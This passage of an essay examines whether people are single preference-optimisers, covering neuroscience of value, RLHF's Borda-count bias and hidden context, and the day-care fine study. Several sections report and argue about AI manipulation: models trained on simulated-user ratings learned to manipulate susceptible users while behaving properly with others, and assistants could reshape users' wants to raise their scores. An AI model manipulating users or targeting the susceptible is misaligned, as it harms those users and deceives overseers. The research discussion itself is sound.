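Centaur can still help researchers find a simpler explanation. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment where people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to generate a candidate rule, in which people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure that penalises both errors and extra parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better). The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In these cases,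 people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted average of the two considerations scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

The researchers used the network without explicit wants to find a model that people can understand and that gives each product something like a score. Cousins and colleagues similarly report that their models of simple decision rules predict people's choices about kidneys at least as accurately as earlier models do. Oh and Gobet recommend using networks like Centaur in this way, to estimate how predictable behaviour is and to show where a theory falls short.

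Centaur may nevertheless have learned a model of agents. Many of the transcripts include a goal, such as winning as many points as possible. Oh and Gobet's models lost only 16 per cent of their advantage without the instructions, so they may have inferred the goal from people's choices and rewards, or not needed it. A better test would be to ask new participants to *lose* as many points as possible. A model that represents goals should be able to predict from the instructions alone how people's choices will change, much as someone who knows that Kasparov wants to win can predict how he will play under new rules.

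Researchers could also look inside the network for a pattern that tracks how much a person values each option. They would then need to change the pattern and check whether the predicted choices change too, preferably in several tasks. Neuroscientists looking for value in the brain face the same problem.

### Neurons that track value

Economists disagree about whether it matters to their field if the brain has one scale of value. Ross recounts that Camerer and two colleagues argued in 2005 that economics should have foundations in neuroscience, though at least two of the three have since qualified that view. Gul and Pesendorfer's position implies that the question doesn't matter to economics. But it should matter to anyone who thinks that preferences explain choices.

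The best-known evidence that the brain has a single scale of value comes from monkeys. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered two monkeys different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, we can say that A is worth three times as much to it. The researchers recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Some neurons fired more as the value of one of the offered juices rose, and others responded to which juice the monkey chose. A third group tracked the value of the chosen juice, whichever it was. In our example, these neurons would fire equally for one drop of A and three of B. The responses didn't depend on which side of the screen the juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes.

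In a later experiment, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad replaced one of the two juices on offer and found that the neurons' response to the other juice didn't change. We would expect this if each option has its own value, and it contrasts with Peterson and colleagues' result for gambles. But Padoa-Schioppa also found that the neurons adjust to the range of values available, so although they may represent different juices on a common scale, the same firing rate can represent a small reward in one session and a large one in another.

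Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher looked for a similar signal in people. In *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007), they scanned the brains of ten people choosing between $20 immediately and a larger amount, from $20.25 to $110, after a delay of six hours to 180 days. They first estimated how steeply each person discounted delayed rewards, using the same hyperbola as Ainslie. For example, $40 in 30 days is worth about $31 now to someone with a discounting parameter of 0.01 per day, but only $16 to someone with a parameter of 0.05. If a brain region represents value, its response to the same offer should differ between these two people in line with how much each values it. They found this pattern in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex.

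Money paid at different dates is still only one kind of good. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) pooled 206 brain-imaging studies and found that parts of the first two regions responded to the value of both money and other rewards, such as food. This is better evidence for a common scale, but each point in a brain image averages the activity of many neurons, which could encode value on separate scales.

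### Two systems, or none

Three years before Kable and Glimcher's study, Samuel McClure and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Separate neural systems value immediate and delayed monetary rewards* (2004). They suggested that one system in the brain responds mainly to immediate rewards, while another treats immediate and delayed rewards more evenly. They had scanned 14 people who chose between smaller gift vouchers sooner and larger ones later. In their model, an immediate reward keeps its full value, and the value of a reward after D weeks is multiplied by βδ^D. If β is 0.75 and δ is 0.99, $25 in two weeks is worth $18.38, so a person prefers $20 today. If both rewards are delayed by another two weeks, the $25 is worth $18.01 and the $20 is worth $14.70, so the person prefers to wait for the $25.

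The ventral striatum and connected regions were more active when one of the vouchers was available that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active for all the choices, and their activity was relatively greater when people chose the later voucher. A defender of the parts model would see this as a struggle between an impatient part and a patient one.

Kable and Glimcher's results count against this interpretation. If the striatum belonged to an impatient system, its activity should fall more steeply with delay than the person's choices implied, but it fell at about the same rate. An immediate reward may also produce more activity simply because people value it more. In a 2010 follow-up, Kable and Glimcher added 60 days to the delay for both options. People were about as impatient as before, and seemed to discount from the earliest date available rather than from the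 present. This is a problem for both McClure and colleagues' formula and Ainslie's hyperbola, which predict that people should become more patient.

The brain regions linked to patient choices may have another role. Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. Participants then chose immediate rewards more often, but didn't rate them as more attractive. This suggests that self-control depends on more than how much people value the options. The result supports a division within the mind, but doesn't show that either part has its own aims.

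Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that the brain computes economic value at all. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), they point out that an animal could learn directly which action to take in each situation, or compare options one feature at a time. A monkey following the rule "take A unless there is more than three times as much B" would make the same choices as one with a scale of value. Larger rewards also attract more attention and cause more excitement and more vigorous movement, so a neuron that seems to track value may be tracking one of these instead.

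Experiments that change neural activity answer part of this objection. Ballesta and colleagues (2020) showed that electrically stimulating a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex can shift its choices between juices. The region therefore probably contributes to choosing, but this doesn't establish that its neurons represent value rather than, for example, attention to one of the juices. Hayden and Niv's objection is also harder to apply to trade-offs an animal has never faced, because a learned rule for choosing between two juices doesn't determine how either compares with a third.

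### A common currency between competing systems

In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making and Intersystem Competition* (2026), the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada defends the view that value is a common currency both for making decisions and for settling competition between systems in the brain. In his talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, he lists research that uses the same kind of learning from reward to explain bodily movements, attention, deliberation and self-control as well as economic choices.

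For example, suppose the smoker's habit system gives smoking a value of 7, and her planning system gives refusing a value of 9. The effort of refusing subtracts 3, leaving 6, so she smokes. If her friend puts the packet away and the effort subtracts only 1, refusing is worth 8, so she abstains. She has two systems, as in the parts model, but her behaviour maximises one quantity, as in the single-optimiser model.

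This would make the two models compatible only if the smoker's planning and habit systems signalled their values without adjusting them strategically, and the rule for comparing those values stayed the same. Bidders at an auction all use the same currency, yet they remain separate players because each may bid according to what he expects the others to do. Likewise, if the planning system gives way tonight based on a prediction that the habit system will be weaker tomorrow, a common currency wouldn't turn the two into a single optimiser.

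Sripada also argues that an agent that learns from reward can't learn a new ultimate standard of reward, because it uses its existing standard to judge what it learns. People can come to care about new things, such as a football team they watched with their father, but only because of things they already found rewarding. Sen's committed person is supposed to knowingly choose what they value less, which such an agent could do only by mistake. Sripada treats the claim that people are agents of this kind as plausible but open to test.

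### What would count against each view

Each view is easiest to test if its defenders commit themselves to a prediction before they see the results.

| View | Should expect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One optimiser with errors | A fixed value for each option explains choices, and one signal in the brain tracks it | Values change with the alternatives in ways that noise and attention can't explain |
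| Players | Changing what people expect of others changes their choices, even if the payoffs stay the same | Models that leave out these expectations predict just as well |
| Several agents | Parts of the mind respond to what other parts will do | A fixed weighted sum of motives predicts every conflict |
| Physical process | Models without wants remain accurate in new situations | Only models that include wants remain accurate there |
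| No privileged model | Different models predict best in different situations | One set of wants predicts best everywhere |
| Norms and reasons | Knowing someone's reason improves predictions in new cases | A utility function chosen without knowing the reason does as well |

Peterson and colleagues' result counts against the simplest version of the first view, though Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's monkeys behaved as it predicts. Evidence on the player model is also mixed. Oh and Gobet cite a study of 90,000 decisions in 2,400 games in which people's strategic sophistication varied between games more than theories with fixed parameters allow. People think about each other, but a modeller can't measure someone's level of reasoning in one game and assume it will be the same in the next.

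To test the view based on reasons, researchers could scan the smoker while she keeps her promise. If her brain's value signal is stronger for refusing than for smoking, that would fit Byrnes's theory that imagined approval is rewarding. If it is stronger for smoking and she refuses anyway, that would fit Sen's account better, provided the signal measures value.

The hardest prediction to check is that one set of preferences explains what a person does in different parts of her life. Psych-101 and Psych-201 contain many kinds of task, but Oh and Gobet point out that neither follows the same person from one experiment to another. Even if a model predicts these data well, we can't tell from them whether the preferences inferred from someone's gambling would also predict how she plays a game or whether she keeps a promise.

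## What goes wrong when a person is forced into one model

An assistant that had learned the smoker's preferences from how she gambles might also use them to plan her evenings, because it had no others, and the plan could be bad. But every model leaves things out, and a poor fit is harmless unless someone acts on the part that is wrong. A critic who says that forcing someone into a model harms her has to show that acting on it left somebody worse off than a realistic alternative would have. Researchers have observed such harm in a few cases. More often they have proved that it could happen under certain assumptions, or argued that it would.

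### Choosing between options one can't compare

Companies that train chatbots ask people which of two answers is better, generally without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this can make a fully rational person look error-prone. In their model, the person judges by two utility functions. When she has to choose, she averages the two, but the weights change from one occasion to the next.

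Suppose a woman judges replies to a bereaved customer by their honesty and their kindness:

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 10 | 5 |
| Gentle | 6 | 9 |
| Gentle, without the typing error | 6.1 | 9.1 |

The weight she gives honesty varies, with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks the frank reply whenever the weight is above 0.5, which happens about 69 per cent of the time, and the gentle reply otherwise. But she always prefers the gentle reply without the typing error to the same reply with it, because the error makes the reply worse by 0.1 whatever the weight. An observer who applies the noisy-choice rule takes inconsistent choices as a sign that two options are close in value, so he would conclude that a typing error matters far more to her than the choice between honesty and kindness.

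Fitting a single utility function to a person also affects whether a machine should consult her. Suppose the machine is certain that her function gives honesty a weight of 0.55, which makes the frank reply worth 7.75 and the gentle one 7.35. If it asks her, she will pick the gentle reply 31 per cent of the time, which lowers the expected value to about 7.63. The machine therefore calculates that it should not ask. Her gentle choices count as mistakes in this calculation, but they aren't mistakes if she can't rank honesty against kindness. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, a machine that learned from 30 noisy choices and kept no record of its own uncertainty never left the decision to the person.

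Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that two options are incomparable, and would represent each person by several utility functions. Under this model, leaving the decision to a rational person is never worse than the machine's other options. But when neither option is better under every utility function, the machine has no basis for acting alone, so it may have to ask the person often.

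Benavoli and colleagues call the current way of training AI systems on preferences "flawed from the start", but their proof doesn't support so strong a claim. It shows what would happen to someone who chose in this way, and the paper doesn't measure how many real comparisons are like this. Companies could measure this by asking people the same questions twice. If Benavoli and colleagues are right, people should change their answers mostly when one option is better in one respect and worse in another.

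### One score for many occasions

The person in that example was inconsistent because her weights varied at random. People also choose differently for good reasons that nobody has recorded. Suppose the household assistant learns how the smoker likes to spend her evenings by asking her to compare two options at a time. On 60 evenings in 100 she is tired, and ranks staying in first, visiting her sister second and going to a party last. On the other 40 she is lonely, and ranks visiting her sister first, going to a party second and staying in last. The assistant doesn't record her mood.

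The *Borda count*, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, gives an option one point for every other option ranked below it. If each evening has a vote, the result is:

| Option | Tired evenings | Lonely evenings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Visit her sister | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Go to a party | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Visiting her sister comes first, although on most evenings she would rather stay in.

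This matters for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard way to train chatbots. A company collects comparisons between answers, uses the noisy-choice rule to fit one score to each answer, and trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the options exactly as the Borda count does. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the choices but is missing from the data, such as the chooser's mood, identity or instructions.

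The assistant's scores would also predict her choices badly. The best-fitting scores predict that the smoker chooses her sister over staying in 58 per cent of the time, but she does so 40 per cent of the time. No set of scores can match her choices in all three pairs, because she always prefers her sister to a party but prefers staying in to either only when she is tired.

Ranking her sister first is less clearly a mistake. Suppose that her first choice is always worth 10 to her and her last choice 0. If her second choice is worth 6, visiting her sister every evening gives an average of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6, while staying in gives only 6. If her second choice is worth 1, visiting gives 4.6 and staying in is better. She would make the same choices between options in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method based only on which options people choose in such comparisons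 can always recover the ranking by average utility. They also prove that the problem disappears if hidden context shifts each option's value independently and with the same distribution, as ordinary noise would.

The same mathematics applies when the contexts are different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps American students from poor families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain 20. Mentioning the grant raises utility by an average of 3.2 units per user, but users prefer the answer without it in four out of five comparisons.

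### How much is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can get. They describe standard training as fitting the utility function of a single "mythical user" to people who disagree. In their model, each real person follows the noisy-choice rule with utilities between 0 and 1. The noise helps because people pick the option they prefer more reliably when they care more about the choice, so the data carry some information about how strongly they feel.

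Noise in people's choices gives only limited help in finding what serves them best on average. If β, which measures how reliably people choose the option they value more, is 5, a person offered the best and worst possible options picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. At that level, if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the highest achievable average utility, even with unlimited data. Standard training can do much worse when designers require the chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. The potential loss then grows exponentially with β. These are worst cases, and the losses in real populations may be much smaller.

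Siththaranjan and colleagues provide some experimental evidence. They used a public collection of comparisons between answers, half judged on which answer was more helpful and half on which was less harmful. They trained scoring models on each half and on both together, then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
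|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores, used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row comes from a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores and judges it by the low end of that range. Steiner proposes a similar rule for a machine deciding whether to serve a strange meal. When the model did not use the low end, it rated the harmful answer higher 32.1 per cent of the time, more often than the single-score model did.

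The experiment shows that forcing two standards into one number does modest harm. It tested scoring models, not chatbots trained with them. It also did not test the Borda count specifically, since almost any way of averaging the two standards would give a figure between 3.7 and 52.4 per cent.

### Changing the voting rule

Later researchers have mostly treated this as a voting problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences amounts to a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example like that of the tired and lonely evenings, but with five people and three colours. Red beats blue by 7 points to 6, although three of the five people like blue best. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025)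 proves that standard training can miss an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, but that this can't happen if one set of scores describes everybody's choices.

Nash learning, an alternative, treats two answers as opponents in a game and looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no other beats on average. A mixture is sometimes necessary because majority preferences can form a circle, as they did for the smoker's three parts. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), such circles become almost certain as the number of people making comparisons grows, if their preferences can take any form. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning's worst-case loss is about the smallest any method can achieve.

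But changing the rule wouldn't help the smoker much, because her problem comes more from the assistant's lack of information about her mood than from how it adds up the votes. Staying in wins both of its head-to-head votes by 60 to 40, so Nash learning would keep her at home every night, including the 40 evenings when she ranks staying in last. An assistant that noticed her mood could give her what she likes best every time.

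Treating a crowd as a single optimiser with a shared score also gives its members a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 100 evenings were 100 customers with the same rankings, the 60 who like staying in could pretend to prefer parties to visits. The totals would then be 120 for staying in, 100 for parties and 80 for visits, so staying in would win. By contrast, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has her own machine, whose only aim is to serve her, gains nothing by lying to it.

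### A reason to make her consistent

All the harms described so far come from a machine having a wrong model of a person. Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argue that a machine might also change the person to fit its model. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay Kulveit co-wrote, points out that alignment is a relation between two systems, so what it requires depends on the person as well as the machine. If the person is in conflict with herself, it is unclear what alignment requires.

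The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group thinks that, on some definitions, a machine that succeeded in serving such a person would also aim to make her more consistent. Suppose the machine's score is the share of the smoker's wants that it satisfies. While she wants both to smoke and to abstain, it can score at most a half on this matter. If she lost either want, it could score 1. Suppose also that helping her lose the craving would take a year, while persuading her to stop worrying about her lungs would take a week. The machine could then reach a full score 51 weeks sooner by persuading her to stop worrying.

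People often want to be more consistent, and the smoker has asked for help with this. A friend who helped her quit would end the conflict between her wants by removing the one she has said she hopes to lose. The scoring rule instead gives the assistant a reason to remove whichever want is easier to remove.

The argument also depends on the assistant being scored by what she wants later. If the score depended only on what she wants today, destroying her resolution would count as a failure. That would protect her from this kind of pressure, but it would create the problem Flint warned of when he imagined a machine that kept serving the wishes an adult had as a child. The research group calls the pressure "potentially dangerous" and says that few people have studied it. The group argues from incentives and gives no example of a machine that has done this.

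### Systems that change what people want

More research exists on the wider problem of machines that influence the preferences they serve. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) cites a study in which the preferences people showed while talking to language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. The conversations may have changed their minds, or people may just be bad at predicting what they will like.

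Suppose a news app is scored on clicks, and a reader who likes local news clicks 5 times a day. If the app shows her angry political stories instead, she clicks 3 times a day for ten days, then acquires a taste for them and clicks 8 times a day. Local news gets more clicks over ten days (50 against 30), but the political stories get more over thirty (190 against 150). An app that learned to maximise clicks over a month would therefore change her taste, even without being told to. She might regret the change if she judged it by her old preferences, but be content with it if she judged it by her new ones.

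Micah Carroll and colleagues studied such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They modeled a person's preferences as something a machine's actions can change, and showed that methods which treat preferences as fixed may reward the machine for changing them. They also compared eight definitions of what a machine should do when preferences can change. Each one either allowed influence that seems objectionable or made the machine too cautious. For example, an app that had to follow the reader's initial preferences could not introduce her to something she might come to love.

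Some of the same researchers later trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else. This is evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation. But the users were simulated, and the models learned to get good ratings, which need not involve any lasting change in what someone wants.

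### A fine for lateness

The best-known evidence that acting on a narrow model can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind with the children when parents arrived late. A simple player model predicts that parents will be late less often if lateness costs more.

Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) describe the experiment in an early draft. It covered ten day-care centres and lasted 20 weeks. For the first four weeks they only counted late arrivals. For the next twelve, six of the centres fined parents 10 shekels per child, then about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. A month's day care cost about $380. The number of late parents roughly doubled at those six centres and did not fall again when the fine ended. There was no such rise at the other four.

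The popular explanation is that the fine led parents to see lateness as a cheap service they were buying, rather than an imposition on a teacher. Suppose guilt had deterred a parent as much as a charge of 15 shekels would have. If a fine of 10 shekels removed the guilt, being late became more attractive.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that a game theorist could accept. The contract between parents and centre didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late. They may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. From the fine, they learned that the worst the centre would do was charge $3. On this account, the parents were calculating players all along, and the fine changed only their information.

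Lateness stayed high after the fine ended. This counts against the simple price model, which predicts a return to the old level, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Parents who had stopped feeling guilty might not start again, and those who had learned that the owner was lenient wouldn't forget it. Both explanations also suggest that lateness should have risen further once it was free. Perhaps $3 was too little to matter either way, in which case a much larger fine might have worked. A better test would use centres whose contracts already state the penalty for lateness. Parents there would learn nothing new about the owner's patience from a small extra fine, so if lateness still rose, loss of guilt would be the more likely explanation.

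The study demonstrated that the fine harmed teachers, though in only a handful of centres. Parents could choose between paying and being punctual, but teachers had no such choice. The harm continued after the fine was removed. These results are evidence against a particular model of the people involved, in which payoffs consist only of money and everybody knows the rules. A model that includes guilt or uncertainty can fit the results, but to predict them, someone would have had to think of adding these factors before the fine was announced.

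In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes makes a broader complaint about designing institutions for calculating players. He describes an attitude, common among cryptocurrency enthusiasts, that assumes everyone is a potential thief and any group may be conspiring against the rest. A householder who thought this way couldn't trust his burglar alarm, because the company that installed it might be planning to rob him. Byrnes thinks hardly anything can get done on this basis. He thinks ordinary institutions work because most people, by his guess about 99 per cent, take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. The day-care study shows how a rule written for the few who break a norm could weaken whatever restrained everyone else.

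### Managing someone

A parent who objects to the fine can at least complain to the owner, but someone whom others treat purely as a mechanism loses even that option. The philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes towards people in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). We normally take a *participant* attitude to one another, in which we resent injuries, feel grateful for kindnesses, and expect reasons and apologies. Towards some people, or at some moments, we take an *objective* attitude and see a person as something to manage, treat, cure or train. Strawson observes that you may fight someone you regard in this way, but you can't really quarrel with him, and you can only pretend to reason with him.

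Suppose the smoker snaps at her friend for offering the cigarette. If he thinks she was rude, he may resent it, and she may apologise. If she explains that she thought he was mocking her, he will stop resenting what she did but still regard her as someone who can be rude. If he puts it all down to nicotine withdrawal, he has nothing to resent or forgive. He may then be kinder and predict her next outburst more accurately, but he has also stopped considering whether her remark could be right.

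Strawson thought the objective attitude suited someone whose mind is badly disordered, and that people could adopt it for a while towards anyone, as a doctor does, or as a relief from the strain of involvement. He didn't think that proving determinism would give us reason to adopt it permanently. We excuse people because of something particular about them or their situation, not because their behaviour has causes, since all behaviour might. He doubted that people could keep up the objective attitude towards everybody, and thought that life without attitudes of involvement would be poor.

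Most people seem to agree that manipulating others should be the exception. Byrnes's essay lists the intuition that manipulating people as though they were car engines is a strange anomaly. He traces this to Approval Reward, the innate mechanism that he thinks makes us enjoy even the imagined approval of others. Someone who manipulates a friend can easily imagine the friend's disapproval, which is unpleasant. Byrnes thinks this mechanism is weak in sociopaths. He expects future AI systems that learn by reinforcement to lack it unless their designers build it in. Without it, exploiting people would be their obvious default.

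If Byrnes is right, he has explained why managing people feels abnormal, but not why it is wrong. In a company that admired skilful manipulators, the same mechanism might make manipulation feel like an accomplishment. Strawson's account doesn't depend on who admires whom, because on his view resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are part of what it is to have a relationship with someone.

The claim of harm in this case rests mostly on argument, and some of the harm is moral, so no experiment could demonstrate it. Treating people as a mechanism is also plainly considerate in some situations. Nobody can reason with the crowd in Pamplona, and an organiser who watches for its circular motion may save lives. But Strawson gives us reason to fear a manager who can see people only as a mechanism, and so doesn't notice when one of them has a point.

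### The defence of strict models

Someone who defends forcing a person into one model can accept most of these examples and still argue that a looser model would have been worse, because nothing could have shown that it was wrong. The assistant's scores implied that the smoker would choose her sister over staying in on 58 per cent of evenings, and a count would have shown 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues measure how much of the variation in people's judgements their model can explain from the answers alone. For one version of the model, the result was above 0.75 for each kind of judgement separately but 0.53 for the mixture, which is a clear sign that something is missing. Even the day-care study was informative only because the simple price model made a definite prediction, which results from just ten centres could contradict.

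Rodemann and colleagues defend strictness on different grounds. They distinguish *empirical* alignment, which fits a machine to people's observed choices, from *prescriptive* alignment, which fits it to principles stated in advance. They argue that people are fairly good at recognising principles of rational choice but rather bad at following them. In many experiments people make circular choices although they fully accept that preferences should be transitive, especially when there are many options and the situation keeps changing. A machine that copied these choices would reproduce mistakes that the people themselves would want to correct. On this view, forcing someone into a transitive model corrects her choices by a principle she already accepts.

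They add that observations of people have biases that more data won't remove. For example, people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't, and some people tend to pick whichever option comes first. Removing such biases always requires an assumption that the data can't supply. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they would prefer designers to state that assumption openly.

Rodemann and colleagues' practical example is less persuasive. It compares two methods of choosing each next word from GPT2-XL, an early language model. The first method scored higher, by 87 to 83, on a measure of how closely the text resembles human writing, while the second scored higher, by 90 to 82, on a measure that rewards coherence and variety. When people compared the results, 66 per cent found the second method's text more coherent. Rodemann and colleagues count this as a success for the measure of coherence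 and variety, which they treat as prescriptive. But coherence and variety are not axioms of rational choice, and the evidence for the measure is itself an observation of what people preferred.

The defence is strongest for principles that people accept when they think about them. Transitivity is probably one, but completeness is not obviously one. Sartre's young man has thought about the choice between his mother and the army and still can't rank them. So the case for correcting circular choices doesn't extend to forcing people to choose between options they can't compare. Benavoli and colleagues also want machines to follow stated principles, but theirs leave out completeness.

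Even the assumption that preferences are transitive needs some care. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a way of questioning people that prevents circular preferences from being recorded. Once someone has said that she prefers x to y and y to z, the machine records that she prefers x to z without asking, which saves a lot of time when there are many options. Now suppose it questions the smoker whose three parts vote on whether to smoke, abstain or leave the party. If it asks about smoking and abstaining, then about abstaining and leaving, it will record smoking as her favourite option. If it asks about abstaining and leaving, then about leaving and smoking, it will record smoking as her least favourite. Both records are transitive, but a third question would reveal the circle, and the machine could then ask her which of her answers, if any, she would like to take back.
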